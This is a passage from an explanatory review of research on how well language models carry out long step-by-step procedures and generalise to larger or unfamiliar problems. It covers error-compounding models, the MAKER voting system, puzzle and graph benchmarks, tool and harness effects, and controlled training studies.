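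*The Deterministic Horizon* also models how errors accumulate. It assumes that the error rate starts at some base level and rises by a fixed amount with each step. For GPT-4o, the fitted base level is 2% and the rise is 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of getting d steps right is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant 2% error rate, it would take about 35. For 95% reliability, the same formula allows only two or three steps. A rising rate fits the results better than a constant one, which agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found. But the researchers also used longer lists for the puzzles that needed more swaps, so some of the rise in the main task may come from the length of the list.

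They interpret the decline as an architectural ceiling, meaning that the models' design prevents them from keeping track for longer. Their main evidence is that training on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to ten swaps, but by only 0.9 points on those with more than 20. This is thin support for a claim about a whole class of models, because they trained only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate solutions. They acknowledge that larger models and datasets are needed to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of data.

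Even taken at face value, the ceiling rises with model size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 19 or 20 swaps, and those with 70 or 72 billion reached 28. Some of the thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. The study reports a threshold of 28 swaps for Llama-3.3-70B and 22 for GPT-4o, yet Llama solved fewer of the puzzles with more than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%). Both results can be true only if Llama's accuracy drops very sharply after 28 swaps.

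### A million moves without an error

A system built around a model can solve problems past the threshold where the model alone fails. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The team, mostly from the company Cognizant, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and gave it no code to run.

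MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software copies both into the next prompt. Because the prompt omits the rest of the history, the context doesn't grow and a record of old mistakes can't influence the model.

In this arrangement, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks. This helps explain the Apple results, where even the early moves seemed less reliable with eight disks than with five. Extra disks don't necessarily make a single move harder, at least when the model is given the strategy. The errors in the Apple study are therefore more likely to have come from planning or from producing a long answer, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

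The system also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which makes the chance of accepting the right answer

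1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

We raise this to the power of the number of moves to get the chance of completing the whole task. Here is the result for 20 disks when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
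| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds only about a third to the number of calls, because the votes usually all go to the right answer. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in 1,000 when its replies were short, and Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

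The formula assumes that votes on the same move fail independently. If the model gives the wrong answer for a position most of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win. The researchers tested 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and the model got no move wrong both times. Some positions in the full task were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

To reduce shared mistakes, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model's replies tend to run long when its reasoning goes wrong. Once replies passed about 700 tokens, roughly one in ten was wrong. When the team discarded badly formatted replies instead of repairing them, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves.

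Sinha and colleagues had tried voting on the running sum with Gemma3-12B, but it helped little. The model answered without written working, and every vote came from the same growing conversation, so the votes probably shared many mistakes. MAKER's votes, by contrast, come from a model that is almost always right and sees only a short, clean prompt.

The researchers did much of the work themselves. They supplied the strategy, decided that one move would count as one step, and wrote the software that runs the loop and counts the votes. Models most often suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, so a model could probably have provided it. The bigger gap is that the system did not divide the task into steps itself, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how one could learn to do that. Dividing the task is easy for Hanoi, where a few numbers describe the position and two correct answers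 match exactly, but it would be much harder for a task like finding a fault in a large program.

MAKER answers LeCun's argument that any error rate above zero eventually ruins a long task, because software corrected the errors without making the model itself more accurate. But the result doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 mini could find the method for an unfamiliar puzzle, or carry out a million moves in its own text.

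### Whether running a program counts

A much simpler way to avoid execution errors is to let the model use a computer. In one condition, *The Deterministic Horizon* let models call a solver for the swapping puzzle. On puzzles with more than 20 swaps, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. This doesn't show whether the models had the algorithm, because the solver already contained it. The models only had to call the solver and report what it returned, and most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in doing so. Lawsen's test required more of the models, because they had to write the Hanoi program themselves.

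The Apple researchers gave little weight to that test because the programs are probably familiar to the models. Models are also worth testing unaided for a more general reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a program, so a model must carry out some steps itself, and that even choosing and calling tools takes reliable execution. A puzzle that a program could solve can therefore stand in for work that a program couldn't do. Meyerson and colleagues defend their use of Hanoi in much the same way.

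Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) take the opposite view in *A Comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"*, arguing that the models failed at execution because the test confined them to text and denied them tools. They call the collapse an "agentic gap". On this view, the Apple study measured the effect of the restriction more than the models' reasoning. Similarly, few people could dictate the 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and a programmer who needed them would write a short script.

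A model that can write a correct Tower of Hanoi program has a general algorithm, even if it learned the algorithm from a textbook, just as a child who learned addition from a teacher can add. Inventing such an algorithm is a separate ability.

The unaided failures are still relevant despite Khan and colleagues' argument. When the program runs, the computer carries out the steps reliably, so the result doesn't show how accurately the model works through steps in its own text. That accuracy still matters for tasks that can't be turned into code.

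Much of the dispute comes from treating the results of different tests as answers to the same question.

| Test | What the researchers supply | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided puzzle | The rules | Can the model find a method and carry it out in text? |
| Running sum | The plan and the information | How long can the model follow a plan without a mistake? |
| MAKER | The strategy, the steps and the voting software | Can a system built on a fallible model complete a very long known procedure? |
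| Ready-made solver | The algorithm, as a tool | Can the model use a tool and report its answer correctly? |
| Program for a familiar puzzle | The rules and a way to run code | Can the model produce a known algorithm in a usable form? |
| Program for an unfamiliar puzzle | The rules and a way to run code | Can the model devise a general algorithm? |

Researchers could best test Apple's claim that models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise by inventing a puzzle with no published solution, asking a model for a program that solves it, and running that program on instances much larger than any in the prompt. If the program kept working, its success would be hard to explain as recall. The model's mistakes in writing out moves wouldn't affect the result.

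## Benchmark results: how far the threshold has moved

The models in the Apple study date from around the start of 2025. If a fixed limit caused their failures, later models should fail at about the same problem sizes. Two kinds of benchmark help test this, but their results are hard to combine. Tests with adjustable difficulty can locate a threshold, but researchers have run them mainly on models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models have scored much higher than earlier ones on benchmarks of unfamiliar problems, but those problems don't come in graded sizes, so they can't locate a threshold.

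### Longer routes and larger grids

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested where models fail on a task whose complexity grows more gradually than the Tower of Hanoi's. The models were given a list of one-way links between numbered points, such as (5, 3) and (3, 6), and asked for a route from one point to another.

The researchers measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it knows which first step is right. Suppose two paths leave the start, and only one reaches the goal, 100 links away. The solver has to follow the paths for about 100 links to find out which to take, so the lookahead is about 100. If only one link leaves the start, the solver has no choice to make, and the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is. They varied the lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of branches at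 the start from 2 to 16, with ten graphs for each combination.

On an older benchmark, NLGraph, OpenAI's o3-mini found 99% of the routes in the hard category and DeepSeek-R1 found 96%, but the average lookahead there was below 2. On the new graphs, accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 failed earlier than the reasoning models. The researchers could afford to test the full o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of the others.

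*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) was much broader, testing 101 models on 44 tasks. A program generates new problems for each test and checks the answers. It leaves out any problem whose shortest solution wouldn't fit within a model's output limit, which deals with the simplest version of Lawsen's objection about length. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What happened as problems grew |
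|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80–90% on 4 × 4 grids, under 10% on 9 × 9 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Most open models did well with 3 to 5 disks and failed with 6 or more |
| Matrix chains (finding the cheapest order in which to multiply a list of matrices) | Good results up to 7–10 matrices, then close to zero |
| Graph colouring (giving linked points different colours) | OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fell from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40 |
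| Cryptarithmetic (finding the digits that letters stand for in a sum) | GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer |
| Arithmetic and sorting | Steady decline |

Accuracy also fell sharply on N-Queens, in which the solver places N queens on an N × N chessboard so that none attacks another.

The odd-looking cryptarithmetic result is plausible because a bigger problem isn't always harder. Each letter stands for a different digit, so a puzzle can have at most ten different letters, and longer words can add clues without adding many unknowns.

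Srivastava and colleagues connect the sharp drops to formal difficulty and class all ten of their hard tasks as NP-complete, meaning no fast method is known for them. At least two are misclassified. A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi, and a standard method solves matrix chains in time proportional to the cube of their length. The models failed on both tasks even though good procedures exist.

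### How sudden the drops are

The Sudoku result compares only two grid sizes, so it can't show whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually between them. But a constant error rate per blank probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose the small grids had eight blanks and the large ones 40. (Srivastava and colleagues give a range of 30 to 50 for Sudoku.) A model that completed 85% of the small grids would then complete about 44% of the large ones at the same error rate per blank. The actual figure was under 10%. Each blank in a large grid is also harder to fill, because there are nine candidate digits instead of four and more ways to reach a dead end.

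Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treat a sudden collapse as evidence that a model relies on heuristics, because they expect a model with a genuine algorithm to decline gradually. This inference fails on their own assumptions, since the p^n rule they use predicts a sudden collapse from occasional slips alone.

They also define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. Even a gently declining curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that accuracy collapsed.

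### Missed links

Rameshkumar and colleagues have better evidence about why models fail, because they read R1's reasoning on graphs with a lookahead of 300 or more. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed, it had overlooked a link partway along the route in 15 and a link leaving the start in five. In two of the 20, it had also invented a link. After overlooking a link, it usually explored the remaining paths correctly.

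These look like execution errors. R1 had a workable search method but couldn't reliably find the next link in a very long list. A model that overlooks one link in 200 would complete 61% of 100-link routes, 37% of 200-link routes and 8% of 500-link routes.

Tests on simple chains, where each point leads to only one other, support this reading. Models still failed on long chains, even though they had no routes to choose between. Listing the links in route order made every model nearly perfect. The researchers take this as proof that the limit is reasoning ability, not token allowances. They are right about the tokens, since R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits and wrote less on the hardest graphs. But reordering the list removed the need to hunt for each link without changing the problem's logic, so the improvement points to a weakness in looking up links.

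In *BeyondBench*, extended reasoning seems to have delayed errors. On a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 127 moves, models without it typically failed at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89. Reasoning models got almost four times as far, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the gain is equivalent to only about two more disks.

### Newer models and the effect of tools

Utsho and colleagues tested more recent models on nine puzzles, three of them from the Apple study. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed more than 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in the Apple study, failed at much lower difficulty levels on most puzzles with many steps or constraints. In River Crossing, the two leading models remained reliable at levels where the others often failed. In Tower of Hanoi, all six models passed the two easiest levels, but only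 Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth. Every model failed at the highest levels of Checker Jumping.

This suggests that newer models can handle larger puzzles, but the study is too weak to show how much larger. Its text describes the levels only in general terms, without giving numbers of disks or checkers, and doesn't report how many times each model attempted each level. If each model had only one attempt per level, every result would be a pass or a fail, so any decline would look abrupt. The paper also omits boat sizes, so we can't rule out that some river crossings were impossible, as they were in Apple's study. Its worked example for a water-measuring puzzle stops one pour short of the goal.

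Nobody seems to have published a sound test of 2026 models on the Apple puzzles. Such a test would cost little to run and would show how far the threshold has moved more directly than the other evidence in this section.

Tool use makes it harder to compare the models that have scores. GPT-5 used tools such as code execution to reach its headline score of 71.7% on the hard tasks in *BeyondBench*. Srivastava and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 models without tools.

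| Model | Hard tasks, unaided | Hard tasks, with all tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 69.8% |

The smallest model scores about as well as the largest when both use tools, but less than half as much when neither does. A ranking based on the tool-aided scores would hide nearly all of the difference in how well these models work through a problem in text. Other headline scores may have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56.2% in the main results but 42.1% in the unaided test, although the notes to the main results mention tools only for the GPT-5 models.

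### Benchmarks built to resist memorisation

Newer models have done far better on problems designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 places the solver in small, game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover the controls and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

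| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both ARC benchmarks, verified the later ARC-AGI-2 score. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark was released. Its page *Claude Opus 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result.

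The FrontierMath figures come from a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and are from different versions of the test. The early score of 5% was on the original 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra's score was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update dealt with errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. These corrections account for only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 58%.

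These results are strong evidence against a fixed inability to solve unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about length generalisation, because a grid puzzle may take only a few steps even when it needs an original idea. A model could become very good at finding such ideas and still lose its place in a 1,000-move list.

Developers can also train models for a benchmark that resists memorisation. Even if the exact problems are secret, developers can generate thousands of similar ones once the format is public. We don't know how much of the improvement came from this kind of training.

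### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls, was different. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. For the higher score, ARC Prize used an adapter with context-management features that OpenAI designed.

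A model exploring an unfamiliar game builds up a long record of moves and results, and it needs to keep what this record shows about the rules and drop most of the rest. If the adapter helps only with this, Astra could already work out the rules and goals of nearly all the environments, and much of its difficulty on the standard harness came from losing information it had already found. MAKER's short prompts helped in a similar way, but its designers also supplied the strategy, whereas a tool for managing context needn't contain any solutions.

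The extra 37 points came from the harness, but the same harness around a weak model might have achieved very little. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is therefore only half right. Running several models with the same harness would show how much the model and the harness each contribute, although the comparison could still favour Astra if OpenAI trained it to use the harness's features.

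The standard harness score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score gives a better idea of what a finished product could do.

### The same logic in different words

A solver with a general algorithm should be equally accurate whether a word problem is about apples or pencils. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), several of whom later worked on the Apple puzzle study, tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by changing the names and numbers in school mathematics questions. Accuracy varied between versions of the same question, and adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Most of the models they tested did not use extended reasoning, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

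In a related claim about memorisation, Srivastava and colleagues report that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K, the source of those school questions, get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated problems. But their chart compares GSM8K with the hard tasks in *BeyondBench*, which include Sudoku and N-Queens. Most people who can do school arithmetic would also do worse on those tasks, whether or not they had memorised any answers.

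Rameshkumar and colleagues offer a better test. They rewrote their graphs as sentences with invented words, such as "If Alyssa is movo, then Alyssa is retil", and asked only for the next step in a proof. The underlying structure was the same, but the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, compared with 100 to 200 for numbered links. With two branches, accuracy levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

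The wording mattered, but this doesn't prove that the models lacked a general method. The sentences made the problems much longer and came in eight different forms, so each link was harder to find. A model that already overlooked links in a tidy list would probably overlook more of them in the sentences.

Irrelevant information also still reduces models' accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted a misleading passage into questions from a graduate economics exam. If working step by step helped models recognise and ignore the passage, reasoning models should have lost less accuracy than models with no reasoning mode. They lost 2.6 percentage points less, but the standard error was 3.0 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

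The paper's conclusion that reasoning "confers no protection" is too strong. Its results are compatible with a benefit of almost nine points or a disadvantage of more than three. The models also differ in many ways besides whether they reason. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off would be a cleaner comparison.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) places results like these in a wider pattern. It calls a failure a robustness problem when a model appears competent but its answers change after a minor alteration to the task, such as reordering the information or rewording a question without changing its logic. Even o1-mini, an early reasoning model that could pass many standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs, could fail when those tests were changed slightly.

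They label some other failures "fundamental", meaning that these failures usually stem from a model's architecture and affect many tasks. Fundamental failures aren't necessarily permanent. They include cognitive biases, which the researchers trace to training data and human feedback as well as architecture, and developers can change all three. We also can't tell from a survey of failures how common they are, or how many remain in newer models.

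### What a moving threshold could mean

Suppose a new model reliably solves the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, while its predecessor could reliably solve only up to eight disks. The new model may have learned a more general procedure, it may be following the same procedure with fewer mistakes, or its training may have included larger puzzles. Any of these would raise the threshold, so we can't identify the cause from the higher threshold alone.

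More detailed measurements could help explain why the threshold has moved. If a model has only become more accurate, its typical first error should come later by about the same factor at every puzzle size. If it has replaced memorised solutions with a general procedure, its early moves should be as reliable with ten disks as with five. If developers have added more puzzles and sizes to its training, it should improve most on those, with a new weak point just beyond them.

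The available results fit more than one of these explanations. Utsho and colleagues found that only DeepSeek V3.2 could solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, yet it failed early on several other puzzles. Its training data could explain that unevenness, but so could a consistent method that suits some puzzles better than others.

Srivastava and colleagues gave five models additional training on 66,000 *BeyondBench* problems, then tested them on new problems from the same generators. Scores rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10–15% on the hard ones. The researchers stress how small the gain on the hard tasks was, but the results also show that more training can raise scores on new problems. We can't tell from this experiment whether the models learned procedures or merely more patterns, because the new problems were of the same kinds as the training ones.

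To separate these possibilities, researchers need to test a model on problem sizes they know were absent from its training data. They can't do this with most released models, because developers don't disclose that data. Rameshkumar and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail beyond the complexity of their training examples, but had to estimate that complexity from public graphs and collections of proofs.

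## Controlled training: models tested outside known training data

Commercial training data is secret, but researchers can train models themselves on data they know. They can then test a model on longer problems, or on new combinations of familiar operations, knowing that it can't have memorized the answers. These experiments are less realistic, because most of the models are small and learn one artificial task. Some studies instead fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further. This gives researchers less control, because the model's original training data remains partly unknown.

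### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an influential test of this kind before reasoning models existed. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. To find out whether lack of practice explained the errors, they fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplications. They did the same with logic puzzles and with a task that involves choosing numbers from a list.

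They drew each problem as a computation graph, in which each point is a value and arrows connect it to the values computed from it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Arrows from 7 and 9 lead to 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width reflects how many values the solver has to handle in parallel.

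GPT-3 learned to solve almost all new problems whose graphs were no wider or deeper than those in its training data, but it failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions didn't fix this. Neither did training long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for step-by-step solutions. Occasional slips probably don't explain the failures, because a model that followed the same procedure at the same low error rate should still have solved many slightly larger problems.

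Dziri and colleagues propose that the model was matching pieces of graphs to ones it had seen in training. For each value in a test problem, they counted how often the whole chain of calculations behind it had appeared in the training data. Chains in correctly solved problems had appeared much more often than chains in problems the model got wrong. This correlation fits the failure on larger graphs, though common chains may also be easier. The models also picked up shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. In one test, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

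Their analysis of errors is less convincing. Most wrong values came from correct steps applied to wrong inputs, which they interpret as a failure to plan and combine steps. But an early error makes every later value that depends on it wrong, so a model that planned perfectly but sometimes made a mistake in carrying out a step would produce the same pattern.

Their mathematical argument that errors compound resembles LeCun's, but it allows for recovery. Suppose a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and returns from a wrong value to the right one with probability c. The chance of having the right value after n steps is then

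s(n) = (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

As n grows, accuracy settles at c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that a model recovers only by luck, so c is tiny. With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, accuracy settles at about 9%. But if a model can notice and repair its mistakes, c is larger. With c at 9% and the same ε, accuracy settles at 90%. The argument is therefore sound for models that can't correct themselves, but it leaves open whether reasoning models can.

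### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used a simpler task and trained most of their models from scratch. The model receives some letters and a list of operations, writes out the intermediate result and then gives the answer. One operation, rotation, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, shifting, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

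| Training | Test | Working and answer both correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same pairs of operations as in the test | New strings | 100% |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 0.01% |
| Strings of four letters | Strings of three or five letters | 0% |
| Two operations (fine-tuned Qwen3-14B) | One operation | 0% |
| Two operations (fine-tuned Qwen3-14B) | Three operations | 0.26% |

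Accumulated errors can't explain the failure on a single operation, because that problem is easier than the ones in training. The model had learned a template for two-step answers, and in one example a model padded a one-step problem to fit it. Similarly, a model trained on four letters gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter question.

Models could also give the right answer after writing incorrect steps. Those trained only on rotate–shift always answered shift–rotate correctly, because the two operations give the same result in either order, but they never wrote the correct intermediate step.

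Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments show that a model can fail to learn a simple general rule even after training on every part of it. But little in the training data required the model to learn the rule. In the shift–shift test, every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a model could ignore the second instruction whenever the first was a shift and still answer correctly during training. Training on a single string length also doesn't show a model that length can vary. When the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths, it handled new lengths better.

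Fine-tuning on very little data, a share of about 0.015%, also fixed the failure on new operations. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the set of familiar cases. They may be right, but the fine-tuned model handled strings that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so it must have reused something it had already learned.

Their theorem adds little to the case. It puts an upper limit on a model's test error, and this limit rises as the test problems become less like the training problems. A model with a perfect general algorithm would also stay within the limit. If the test lengths never occur in training, the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so any test result is consistent with it.

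### Whether the models were too small

Goedecke objected in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the main model in the original version had only about 600,000 parameters, far too few to support conclusions about reasoning models. The revised version largely answers this objection. It covers models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all of which failed in similar ways.

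The fine-tuned models are a weaker test of what large models can do than their size suggests. Each trained on about three million examples, counting repeats, in one narrow format. This may have taught Qwen3-14B to apply the two-step template to every question, even if varied examples could have taught it to follow the instructions more flexibly.

Goedecke also argues that the task involves computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or change direction. This objection matters for claims about reasoning in general, but less for whether models learn general algorithms, since learning to follow a fixed rule is the simplest case of learning one. He is right that these short exercises leave no room for self-reflection, because a model that writes one intermediate string and then answers has no chance to check the string's length.

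### When written proofs help

If written working only reproduced familiar templates, it should help little on problems longer than those in training. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found that how much it helps depends on the shape of the task. They built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

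The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to decide whether statements were true. One group learned to write a proof first, and the other learned to give the verdict directly. The researchers trained both groups on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

They describe each family of statements by its depth, the number of steps in a proof, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. A family can be broad and shallow, like a round boule loaf, or narrow and deep, like a baguette. Writing proofs generally helped on the two broad families, especially in larger models, but direct answers did better on the two narrow ones. The gap reached about 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest family, which concerns whether pigeons can fit into a set of holes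 without sharing.

Models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts. Their main failure was that, on deep problems, they often kept writing and never reached a verdict. This looks more like difficulty carrying out many steps than a lack of logical ability. The training proofs also included the dead ends of a search, so a model had to reproduce a long procedure even when a shorter one might have settled the question.

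The direct models' success is not good evidence that they learned to reason deeply, either. The answer is only true or false, and a narrow family may allow a shortcut. In the narrowest family, the model only has to check whether one proposition appears in a list of others. Tong and colleagues also scored only the verdict, and some correct verdicts followed invalid proofs.

To test whether the pattern was specific to logic, the researchers trained a one-layer network on a simpler task, in which symbols form separate chains and the model must determine whether one symbol leads to another. The number of chains sets the breadth, and their length sets the depth. After training on nearby pairs, the network that listed the intermediate symbols did well on distant pairs regardless of the number of chains. The accuracy of the network that answered directly fell with roughly the square of the number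 of chains.

Depth had the opposite effect. The longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of its width when it wrote out its working. Doubling the depth would require about twice the width for direct answers and four times the width with working. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of picking the relevant symbol out of a longer list.

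This second task needs less inference than it appears to, because all the false examples paired symbols from different chains. The network only had to recognise whether two symbols were in the same chain and could ignore their order.

### Search in hidden states

Latent reasoning gives a model more computation without long written working. The model's internal state after one run becomes the input to the next, without being turned into a word. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, September 2026) compared this with other methods. In each problem, the model is given a set of links in the form "A is B" and must pick which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point.

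Researchers trained five versions of a four-layer network from scratch on 400,000 problems with routes of three to six links, then tested them on routes of seven to 12 links.

| Version | What happens before the answer | Accuracy on longer routes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Clearly below the latent versions |
| Chain of thought | The model writes out the shortest route | Lowest |
| Pause | The model processes six identical placeholder tokens | Clearly below the latent versions |
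| Full latent | The model passes its hidden state forward through six steps and can still consult the question | Second highest |
| Bottleneck latent | The same, but the model must answer from the six hidden states alone | Highest |

The chain-of-thought version had been highly accurate on routes of three to six links, though less so on the longer ones. Cheng and Zhang traced its later failure to a shortcut. In the training graphs, the correct first step tended to lead to a point with fewer incoming links and more outgoing ones. When they rearranged links so that this cue favoured the wrong branch, the chain-of-thought model often followed it. The direct and pause versions relied on a different cue, the number of links into each candidate. Changing either cue had little effect on the latent versions.

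The worked solutions used in training probably put chain of thought at a disadvantage. They showed only the shortest routes, with no dead ends or backtracking, so the model had to know which branch was correct before it had written anything about either. The reasoning models discussed earlier can explore a branch and return. The researchers also generated the longer test problems differently, which may have removed cues that worked in training. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects a change in the graphs as well as the greater depth.

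Cheng and Zhang claim that the bottleneck version learned a search algorithm. Suppose the start leads to A and B, and A leads to C. The first hidden state represents the start. One attention head, a component that retrieves information from elsewhere in the input, finds the links that begin there and retrieves A and B. Another part of the network combines these with the state, which then represents the points reached so far. The next step retrieves C in the same way, while several heads check the two candidates against the current state. Six steps are enough for 12 links because one step can advance the search by more than one link.

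To test whether the model searches outwards, the researchers swapped two links at a chosen depth so that the other candidate became correct. They then copied one hidden state from the altered problem into the model's run on the original. A change near the start affected the answer from an early step and a deeper change only from a later one, as expected of an outward search. They also identified eight of the network's 20 components that were enough to reproduce most of its answers on longer problems. With only these active in the hidden steps, the model matched the full network's answer in 90.9% of those problems, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight.

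This is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the network learned a procedure. It is less clear that the procedure explains the generalisation, because the full latent version did nearly as well on longer routes but showed a less distinct pattern. The experiment shows that a network can search about twice as deep as it did in training. It doesn't test whether the method works on much larger graphs, because the longer routes were all in graphs with 28 points and 38 links.

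### Learning length from a related task

A model may also learn to handle longer problems by practising related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition with numbers of up to 16 digits. This alone didn't teach them to add longer numbers, but they did much better when they also practised two related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column while ignoring carries, and marking where carries occur. For 47 + 85, the first task gives 22 and the second marks a carry in both columns. Together, these tasks contain most of what a model needs for ordinary addition, though neither gives the sum.

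In the best runs, the networks could then add numbers almost as long as those in the related tasks. Subtracting longer numbers also helped, and the same effect appeared in text manipulation and in finding routes through mazes. Copying the first of two long numbers didn't help, so seeing longer inputs wasn't enough. In most cases, transfer was better when the two tasks used the same attention heads, which suggests the network was reusing part of one method for the other.

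Transfer was unreliable. Networks identical except for their random starting weights gave very different results, and accuracy on the longer sums rose and fell during training. Transfer worked best when the training lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. The networks had not learned a general algorithm for addition, but they could add numbers much longer than any they had been trained to add.

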